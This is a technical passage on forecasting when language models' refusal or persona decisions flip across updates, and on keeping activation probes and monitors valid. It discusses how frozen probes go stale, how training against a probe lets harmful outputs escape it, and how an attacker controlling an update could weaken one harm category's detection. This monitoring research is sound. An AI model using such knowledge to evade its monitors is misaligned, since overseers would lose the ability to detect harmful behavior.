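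The weakest decisions can also flip well before the average margin is forecast to reach zero. Suppose the margins of different prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and all of them fall by 0.4 per update. Half the decisions will have flipped after 12.5 updates, but 5% will have flipped after only 4.3. A tester who cares about the first flips should therefore forecast a low percentile of the margins, or each prompt separately.

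### A formula for context and steering

A tester who knows enough about what moves a margin can replace the straight line with a formula. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived one for a model that gradually adopts a persona because of examples in the context, steering, or both. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief that the persona applies and updated it by Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the log-odds after seeing the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of the evidence.

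If every example carried the same weight, N examples would contribute an amount proportional to N. Earlier experiments had found that a model's predictions improve with context according to a power law, so each additional example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by a discount proportional to N^(−α), which leaves a term in N^(1−α). For steering, they assume that the log-odds depend linearly on the activation's component along the persona direction. Adding s times that direction then shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to s, whatever the input. The full formula is

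L = b + a·s + γ·N^(1−α)

where L is the log-odds in favor of the persona, b is the starting value, and a and γ set the strength of steering and of the examples. While the model favors its default behavior, L is negative and the margin is −L. The decision flips when L = 0, so

γ·N^(1−α) = −(b + a·s)

and the number of examples at the crossing is

N* = [−(b + a·s) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b + a·s is already positive, the model favors the persona without any examples.

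If b = −6, γ = 1 and the power is 0.5, the examples contribute √N. Without steering, the crossing is at 6² = 36 examples. With steering that adds 2, it is at 4² = 16.

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, steering worth +2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

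After 16 unsteered examples, the log-odds have moved two-thirds of the way to zero, but the probability of a persona answer is only 12%. A change to the model that raised b by 2 would have the same effect as the steering. It would barely change the answers in an empty conversation but would cut the context needed for a flip by more than half.

In the same example, the forecast also depends heavily on the horizontal scale. Suppose a tester has readings only at 9 and 16 examples, where the log-odds are −3 and −2. A straight line in √N gives the correct crossing at 36. A straight line in N gives 30, and a straight line through the probabilities gives 53. The forecast is also sensitive to errors in the power. With the other values unchanged, a power of 0.55 puts the crossing at 26 examples and 0.45 puts it at 54.

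### How well the formula predicted crossings

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and it answered yes or no. Up to 128 example exchanges preceded each question, all with answers that matched the persona. For each combination of context length and steering strength, they used 100 random sets of examples and averaged the probability of an answer matching the persona.

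They then fitted the formula to most of the steering strengths and predicted the results for the rest. The correlation between predicted and observed crossing points was r = 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, and the formula still predicted its answer probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

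This is weaker support for forecasting than the correlations suggest. The formula was fitted to data from all context lengths, including those beyond the crossing, and the test data differed only in steering strength. Someone forecasting a flip has readings only from before it. A closer test would fit the formula to short contexts and predict the crossing in longer ones. A high correlation also doesn't rule out large errors, because predictions that were all double the true values would still have a correlation of 1.

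The inputs were also simpler than ordinary conversations. Every example supported the persona, whereas a real context contains evidence for and against it, along with much that is irrelevant. The formula describes averages over many contexts, so a particular conversation may cross earlier or later than the formula predicts. Steering followed the formula only within a limited range. Beyond that range, the answers drifted toward a 50% probability even with long contexts. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

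### Forecasting the rarest behaviors

A developer may also want to know when a very rare behavior will first appear as more people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behavior. This may be above zero even if the query has produced only refusals. The forecast uses the queries with the highest probabilities, since most of the risk often comes from them.

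The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a big sample behave. For one common type of distribution, the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line at the high end:

log S(ψ) = c·ψ + d

where S(ψ) is that share and c is negative. A score that only one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

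ψ(n) = −(log n + d) / c

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. Each tenfold increase in n then adds 0.5 to the score.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
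| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

By the same line, a query that produces the behavior more often than not should turn up about once in 5 million.

The line provides three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen cutoff, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once:

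1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if every query is nearly safe. If each of 10,000 independent queries has a one in 10,000 chance of flipping the model's decision, the chance of at least one flip is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

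But some forecasts were far off. The average error in the worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors were in tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method's predictions of when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

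### More queries or a changed model

In these forecasts, n is the number of queries to a fixed model, all drawn from the same distribution. The worst query gets worse as n grows, even though the model doesn't change. A forecast that risk will rise with use is therefore not evidence of drift, and it can't show what the next update will do.

A tester can separate the two effects by running the same queries on each version. Because the number of queries stays constant, any rise in the highest scores beyond measurement noise comes from the model. The tester can also use the score to compare the sizes of the two effects. In the example, an update that raised all the high scores by 0.5 would increase the worst-query risk as much as a tenfold increase in traffic.

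Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to measure how close a model is to an unwanted behavior and to forecast how long the deployment can continue at low risk. They did not test this use. An operator who tries it should compare the highest score so far with the highest score expected after that many queries, because a running maximum never falls.

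### Predicting which prompts will change

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It affects some questions much more than others, and Zhang and colleagues asked whether the original model's activations could predict which ones.

They recorded the activations for each question, without an answer, before the narrow fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression that used the squared component of each activation along 150 random directions to predict the question's alignment score after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Randomly shuffling the scores showed that this was very unlikely to be chance. They used 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark and 1,414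 everyday user questions.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the original model can't fully explain the misalignment, because fine-tuning it on different datasets produced different patterns of misalignment. They also had to train their regression on scores from a model that had already been fine-tuned. A developer could fine-tune a trial copy, score it on a few hundred questions, and use the regression to choose which other prompts to monitor. The method doesn't estimate how many training steps it will take to flip the decision on a prompt, and a low alignment score doesn't necessarily mean the decision has flipped.

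### Critical slowing down

Some forecasting methods use changes in how a quantity fluctuates instead of extending its trend. Ecologists developed them for lakes, fisheries and other systems that can collapse suddenly. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) traces much of this research to a 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which identified patterns that may precede sudden shifts in many kinds of systems. The best-studied pattern is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

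A ball in a valley is a common illustration. While the valley is steep, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As conditions worsen the valley flattens, so the ball returns more slowly and wanders further. In the simplest mathematical version, a quantity X follows

dX = −k·X dt + c dB

where k is the strength of the pull toward the stable point and c dB is random noise of strength c. Once the fluctuations settle, the variance of X is c²/(2k), and the correlation between two readings one unit of time apart (the autocorrelation) is e^(−k). If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer may therefore see a warning in the fluctuations while the average has barely moved. Experimenters have found such signs in yeast, in cyanobacteria and in a lake that they pushed toward a sudden shift by adding predatory fish.

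The theory applies to tipping points where the pull toward the current state fades away. The standard case is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state and an unstable one merge and disappear, and the system moves to a distant state.

A refusal margin that declines steadily across updates need not behave this way. Zero is the value at which the two options are equally likely, and the process that moves the margin need not change there. For example, each update could lower the margin by 0.4 nats while the standard deviation of readings stays at 0.3 nats, whether the margin is 5, 1 or −1. Under greedy decoding, the decision would still flip abruptly at zero. There may also be no recovery to time, since a deployed model's weights don't change between updates.

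The variance of sampled answers can be mistaken for the signal. If the model refuses with probability p, the variance of a single answer (counted as 1 or 0) is p(1 − p). This rises from 0.001 at a margin of 6.9 nats to 0.25 at a margin of zero. The increase comes entirely from the change in p, so it adds no information beyond the margin.

Ecologists look for indirect signs of a tipping point because they usually don't know where it is. A tester who can measure the margin knows that the decision flips at zero, so they can observe the distance directly.

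### Where slowing down fails as a warning

Even in systems that do have tipping points, the warning signals often fail. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes three kinds of shift that give no gradual warning. A large outside shock can push a system into another state, a chance fluctuation can do the same, or conditions can change too fast or too unevenly for a trend to appear.

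They also measured how well the signals work under favorable assumptions. They fitted two models to each of three datasets, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation, and simulated 500 series from each. They then compared a test for rising variance with a test of which model made the data more likely. With false alarms limited to 5%, the tests caught these shares of the approaching transitions:

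| Data behind the simulations | Rising variance | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 5.0% | 34% |
| Onset of an ice age, from Antarctic ice | 5.4% | 100% |

In two of the three cases, rising variance did no better than chance. The model comparison did better because it tested for a specific pattern, but it depends on having roughly the right model.

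Looking only at systems that collapsed can also make chance fluctuations look like warnings of a tipping point. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated a population whose conditions never changed and selected the 266 runs that died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses, although no tipping point was approaching. To cross the boundary by chance, a population has to make a quick run of steps in one direction, which looks like a trend. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) found the same pattern before any unusually large fluctuation, even in a system with only one stable state, so the pattern doesn't predict a transition.

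The same bias can affect research on language models. If a tester collects only decisions that flipped and looks back at their margins, many of the margins will have declined before the flip, even if they were fluctuating at random. The tester also has to count how often similar declines ended without a flip.

Boettiger and colleagues list cases in which variance falls or stays level before a sudden shift, rather than rising. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) explains one way variance can fall. If the valley holding the system narrows while its walls stay the same height, the pull toward the center gets stronger, so variance and autocorrelation fall. But the edge also gets closer, and the system escapes sooner. In the paper's simulations of a population losing its territory, both signals fell by more than half while the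 risk of extinction grew.

Tests of these signals have had mixed results. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) examined brain recordings from before 105 seizures in 28 people. About one recording site in seven showed a difference before seizures that did not appear when seizure times were randomly shuffled, and most of those sites showed signs of faster recovery, not slower. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network on simulated physical transitions to combine many signals. On abrupt shifts in four climate models, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

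Critical slowing down could still matter for AI systems with feedback, such as models trained on their own output. *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) argues that such models lose their diversity suddenly, without any rise in variance or autocorrelation. It supports this with a simplified mathematical model and a two-layer transformer with a 50-token vocabulary. But in the paper's equations, each step multiplies a small disturbance by a factor that rises to 1 at the threshold. Recovery should therefore slow down as the threshold approaches, even if the collapse is sudden. This makes the claim that there is no warning doubtful.

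### What breaks an extrapolation

A forecast of a margin can fail even when the past trend is real. In the six-version example, the fitted margin after version 5 is 3 nats, and the interval puts the crossing no earlier than version 9.4. If the next update uses a new kind of training and lowers the margin by 4 nats, the decision flips at version 6. The interval doesn't allow for this because it reflects only the variation among the earlier, smaller updates. A tester can fit separate trends to different kinds of update, but a kind that has never occurred has no trend to fit. Measuring the margin on a trial copy before release is safer than extrapolating to a new kind of update.

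The threshold can also move, because many readings are proxies for the true margin, whose threshold is fixed at zero. Suppose a projection of 3.0 falls by 0.1 per update, and the model stops refusing when it reaches 2.0. The forecast is ten updates, but if each update also raises the threshold by 0.1, the crossing comes after five. Context can shift a threshold too, as it did when Wang and colleagues added unrelated passages to prompts. A forecast based on short, clean prompts may therefore put the crossing too late for an assistant that gathers more text every week.

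A change in the inputs can create a trend or hide one. If users start asking harder questions, the average margin in live traffic falls even though the model hasn't changed. Lu and colleagues found that the persona projection can also fall within a conversation because of what the user has just written. Using a fixed set of prompts removes this effect, but the set may gradually stop resembling what users send. If it does, the tester also needs to run recent prompts on both the old and new versions to see whether the trend holds for them. Attackers are harder to allow for, because they can change their queries in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues left such adaptive attacks to future work.

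## Checking that the measurement survives model updates

A series of projections shows a trend only if the probe measures the same thing in every version of the model. An update can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, but it can also change the direction in which the activations encode that tendency. A frozen probe, which keeps the weights fitted to an earlier version, may give a lower reading in either case. If only the encoding changed, the probe is out of date and the model's decisions are no closer to flipping than before.

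### How a rotation can look like drift

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. The prompts it refuses average (2, 0) and the prompts it answers average (−2, 0), so the probe's direction is (1, 0) and a typical refused prompt has a projection of 2. An update then rotates every activation by 60 degrees, and it rotates the weights that read those activations by the same angle. The outputs stay the same, because rotating two vectors together leaves their inner product unchanged. The refused prompts now average (1, 1.73), and the frozen probe reads

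2 × cos 60° = 1

The reading has halved, although the behavior is the same. Refitting the probe to the new activations gives the direction (0.5, 0.87) and a reading of 2 again.

A real weakening could produce the same frozen reading. If the update had instead moved the two groups to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the frozen probe would also read 1, but so would the refitted one. Small rotations change the frozen reading little, because it depends on the cosine of the angle. A 10-degree rotation lowers it by 1.5%, and a 30-degree rotation by 13%.

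### Which updates make probes stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. There were 2,520 cases, one for each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

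| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast probably arises because quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original model's computation, while fine-tuning is not designed to keep the internal coordinates in place. Probes applied to the model's response also lost more than probes applied to the prompt (0.082 against 0.030 in the 12 cases Duan compared). This matters for persona projections, which usually average over response tokens.

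Probes for personal information had big drops most often, in 57.1% of cases, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for a monitor that Duan calls refusal-compliance. Despite its name, that last monitor separates unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them. Its stability is therefore little evidence that a probe for the model's own decision would be stable, especially since fine-tuning can move the refusal direction.

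Even that stability may not be general. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on the same set of prompts and then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 8.0 to 9.8 points (out of 100) on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.8 to 8.1 on the 7-billion one. Quantization lowered it by 0.2 to 3.6 points. In Duan's data, at most about 12% of the fine-tuned cases for this monitor can have lost 5 points or more. Different fine-tuning data may explain the gap, but an operator can't infer a probe's durability from a published benchmark.

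### What refitting recovers

The signal usually survives the update. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and the retrained probes regained a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, called realignment, needs no new labels. The operator runs the same prompts through both versions and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation h′ as close as possible to the old activation h, then applies the frozen probe to A·h′. In a test of 216 cases, realignment repaired all 111 that were stale, by a lenient standard that required the probe only to regain half the lost AUROC or get above 0.70.

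Probes can decay quickly while a model is still training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift), fitted without labels, fully restored them. A pure rotation recovered only about half of what they had lost. The 60-degree example is therefore too simple, because real updates also stretch activations.

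An experiment by Bakker and Louizos supports the same conclusion. They trained probes on the angles between each prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. With six layers combined, these probes lost only 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the larger one. Recomputing the anchors on the updated model gave no consistent improvement, though it would have restored every angle exactly if fine-tuning had only rotated the activations.

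Refitting a probe after a model update doesn't always fully restore its score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the loss may have occurred because the model no longer encodes the information, or encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

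### A stable ranking with a shifted scale

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a trend depends on their values. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and an operator's threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, including those of harmful prompts, the AUROC stays the same, but the probe now flags 9% of harmless prompts.

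Real releases produce such shifts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted harmfulness probes to public models, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the models' successors. In 10 of 18 tests the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

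The largest rise in the false-alarm rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. An operator would probably notice that many false alarms, but missed harmful prompts are harder to notice. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

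Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only stored harmless prompts. The operator scores them on both versions, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each set of scores, and estimates how much the flag rate has changed:

G = Φ(−(T − μ₁) / σ₁) / Φ(−(T − μ₀) / σ₀)

Here T is the threshold, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new versions. In the example above, G is about 9. One rule classed a probe as damaged when G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. It caught 92% of the probes whose flag rate had actually doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Resetting the threshold using the harmless prompts' new scores brought the flag rate back to its target.

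Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. With one of the two fitting methods that Shire and Kim tried, the flag rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test, even though realignment preserved the AUROC. Duan's finding that every repair succeeded therefore applies to ranking, and an operator who tracks the values themselves still has to check them.

### Confidence as a misleading health check

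A classifier can fail while its confidence stays high. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated drift for a classifier that detects toxic comments from a Qwen model's embeddings. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate. The AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence depends on a score's distance from the boundary, and the noise pushed many scores to the wrong side without bringing them much closer on average.

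The perturbation turned each embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues give. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a typical length of 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. Their figure would be right for a push of 0.02 along a single direction. The noise also differed at random from one comment to the next, so no realignment could undo it, whereas a real update tends to move similar inputs in similar ways.

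The study also reports a collapse to chance after moving every embedding along one fixed direction. This result is hard to explain, because such a shift should leave the ranking almost unchanged. The study is a good reason not to rely on average confidence, but it is weak evidence about how much damage a real update does.

### Directions that last

Some readouts stay accurate through very long training. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, then tested them on later checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Their best probe is a small transformer that reads activations from every layer. Trained at step 200,000, it had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the last checkpoint, more than a million steps later. The AUROC of a probe built with LoRA fell from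 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period. Linear probes were weak, with an average AUROC of 0.581 on the one checkpoint where Liu and colleagues compared all the designs.

However, a probe could keep its ranking by recognizing hard questions, which tend to stay hard throughout training. A test on deliberately damaged models suggests this is part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a checkpoint's weights, its actual average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the score the probe predicted fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.760. The probe still ranked the questions well, but its predictions reflected less than a third of the decline that someone tracking drift wants to measure.

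Persona directions also settle early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 checkpoints of one OLMo model. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, but the directions changed less between checkpoints as training went on. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the model after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

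Steering can work with a less accurate direction than measurement requires. If an old direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the final one, adding a large multiple of it still pushes activations toward the trait. Projecting activations onto it, however, would capture only 30% of a movement in the final direction, mixed with whatever else varies along the old one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering, so their results suggest that a direction from late pretraining may need little correction, but they don't establish that its readings stay comparable after post-training.

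### Training against the probe

Ordinary updates make a probe stale by accident, but training a model to lower the probe's score directly favors changes that make it stale. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on a version of Mistral and a version of Llama that both readily comply with harmful requests. At each step the model wrote answers, and the training loss pushed the answers' activations to the harmless side of a probe's boundary. The table compares three ways of handling a single linear probe. Before training, a fresh probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.89 on Llama.

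| Probe during training | Effect on harmful answers | AUROC of a fresh probe afterward (Mistral, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Remained common, though the probe's loss fell to zero | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Updated after every step | Fell substantially | 0.87, 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch after every step | Fell substantially | 0.88, 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the activations of harmful and harmless answers moved across the boundary together, so the probe no longer flagged the harmful ones. A fresh probe could still distinguish the two groups because they stayed separable. The updated and refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed, and at 90 degrees the new direction has no component along the original.

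At the checkpoints chosen for evaluation, the improved models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. More often, they changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced garbled text. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A refusal margin would have shown little of this improvement. A fresh probe can also mislead in such cases. In another harmless recipe, one gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

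A developer who never trains on the probe could create a milder version of the same problem by repeatedly releasing whichever candidate has the best reading. At least one probe should therefore play no part in training or selection.

### A procedure for each update

When the first version is deployed, the operator stores a few hundred reference prompts, along with that version's decisions, output margins and activations. The set needs to include prompts with clear decisions, prompts with narrow ones, and harmful examples from every category that matters. In experiments by Shire and Kim, an attacker who controlled an update could weaken detection of one category of harm without triggering either the AUROC rule or the check on harmless scores. Labeled harmful prompts from each category revealed the attack.

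After each update, the operator can then:

1. Run the reference prompts on the new version and record its decisions and output margins.
2. Apply the frozen probe and record the average score of each group of prompts, as well as the AUROC.
3. Refit the probe by the original method on half of the prompts, and read the other half with it.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between the old and new directions. Compare it with the similarity between two probes fitted to different samples on the same version, since those also differ a little.
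5. Compare the two probes' readings with the output margins.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Output margin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The encoding moved and the frozen probe is stale |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The model's preference for its decision weakened |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | The change lies in later layers or along another direction |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The probed layer lost the signal, but the decision doesn't depend on it |
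| Falls | Steady | Falls | The preference weakened, and refitting hid the change |

The last pattern is easy to misread as staleness because the two probes disagree in the same way as in the first pattern. Refitting can hide a real change by moving the probe's zero point. Suppose refused prompts have a projection of 2, answered prompts −2 and a borderline prompt 0.5, with the boundary at 0. An update that makes the model less inclined to refuse anything lowers all three projections by 1. The borderline prompt is now at −0.5 on the frozen probe, and the model answers it. But the refitted probe's boundary is midway between the two groups, at −1, so the prompt is still 0.5 above it, on the refusal side.

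Refitting can also change the scale. When two groups move closer together, logistic regression may fit larger weights, which keep the scores as far apart as before. Realignment can hide the same change. If an update really moves the groups from (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a matrix fitted to those prompts will double the first coordinate and restore the old reading. Fitting the matrix on prompts unrelated to the decision reduces this risk, but those prompts may not show how the relevant direction moved.

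An operator who refits the probe after every update and keeps only the newest version can miss a slow decline entirely, because each refit adjusts for one small step of it. Keeping the original probe's readings over time alongside the refitted probe's preserves the evidence of the decline.

To put the refitted readings on a common scale, the operator can fit a line on each version that predicts the output margin from the projection:

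m ≈ c · p + d

where m is the margin in nats, p is the projection, and c and d are refitted for each version. The operator can then convert projections to nats, including those of prompts whose own output margin is hard to read. If the fit becomes much worse after an update, the projection no longer follows the decision closely enough to continue the series.

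## Setting an alarm threshold and scoring its warnings

Even if a reading stays comparable across updates, an operator still has to decide which value should raise an alarm. A more sensitive threshold misses fewer flips but produces more false alarms. The operator also needs to know how early the alarms come, because an alarm that goes off after a decision has flipped is too late to prevent the flip.

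### Classifying, detecting and warning

Many failures begin at a particular token. A response may be harmless for three paragraphs and then turn harmful, or it may start repeating one sentence until it reaches its length limit. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks in monitoring for such failures. Response classification means judging the finished response. Failure detection means raising an alarm during the failure. Early warning means raising one before the failure begins, while there is still time to stop or redirect the model.

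AUROC can't distinguish these tasks because it is usually computed from the highest token score in each response, wherever that token is. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering real probes' scores in two ways that gave the same AUROC. At most 2% of the first alarms came before the failure when they kept only the highest score in each response, compared with about 95% when they shuffled the scores within each response.

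Measuring how soon an alarm comes is useful only if someone has also marked where the failure starts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that flagged incorrect math solutions about halfway through, on average. Nobody had marked the first mistake in each solution, so these alarms could have come before or after it.

### Setting the threshold

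De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol called PREWARN, for "pre-onset warning evaluation":

1. Label which responses fail, and mark the onset of each failure.
2. Choose a false-alarm budget, and set the threshold on validation data that played no part in training the monitor.
3. Run the monitor on separate test responses without changing the threshold.
4. Compare the position of each alarm with the onset.

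The threshold is the lowest value that keeps the share of healthy validation responses raising an alarm within the budget. A response counts as raising an alarm if any of its tokens does. With 1,000 healthy responses and a 5% budget, the tester takes the highest score in each response and sets the threshold just above the 51st highest of these, so that 50 responses raise an alarm.

The share in the validation data is only an estimate of the true false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues describe two ways to allow for this. One keeps the rate within the budget on average, over many possible sets of calibration data. If k of n healthy cases raise an alarm, it requires

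(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

so a 5% budget needs at least 19 healthy cases. The other keeps the rate within the budget with a stated probability, such as 95%, and needs more data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% budget then takes at least 59 independent healthy cases, and a 10% budget at least 29. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance that 59 healthy cases would all stay silent is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that worked in a web browser, only 23 independent healthy cases were available. No threshold qualified even for the 10% budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

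Both methods assume that later cases resemble the calibration cases. Gao also tried to predict when an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. Another monitor in the same experiment had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

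### Scoring alarms against the onset

PREWARN uses several measures because each one can mislead by itself.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failing responses that raise any alarm |
| Early-warning rate | Among failing responses that raise an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset |
| Lead | Onset position minus first-alarm position, as a median over the same responses |
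| Warning coverage | Share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags |
| Pre-window coverage | Share of all earlier tokens that the monitor flags |

Suppose a failure starts at token 1,000, and a monitor first flags token 850 and flags 64 of the 256 tokens before the failure. Its lead is 150 tokens and its warning coverage is 25%. If it had first flagged token 1,040, its lead would be −40 tokens.

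A monitor that flags tokens everywhere has high warning coverage, so the tester has to compare this with its pre-window coverage. The early-warning rate needs a different comparison, because alarms at random positions also precede many onsets, especially late ones. PREWARN therefore includes random alarms, which flag every token with the same small probability q. The tester chooses q so that the expected share of healthy responses with an alarm equals the budget. For a response of T tokens, the chance of at least one random alarm is

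1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

A monitor has found a sign of the coming failure only if it warns more often than random alarms do.

### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues applied the protocol to repetition loops in three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. On the main test set, 3% to 9% of responses fell into a loop that lasted until the token limit. A language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test response that reached the limit. The reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the loops in each model, but changed the marked starting point in 8% to 26% of them.

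The researchers trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. On Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response reached the length limit had an AUROC of 0.999, although it could never give a warning.

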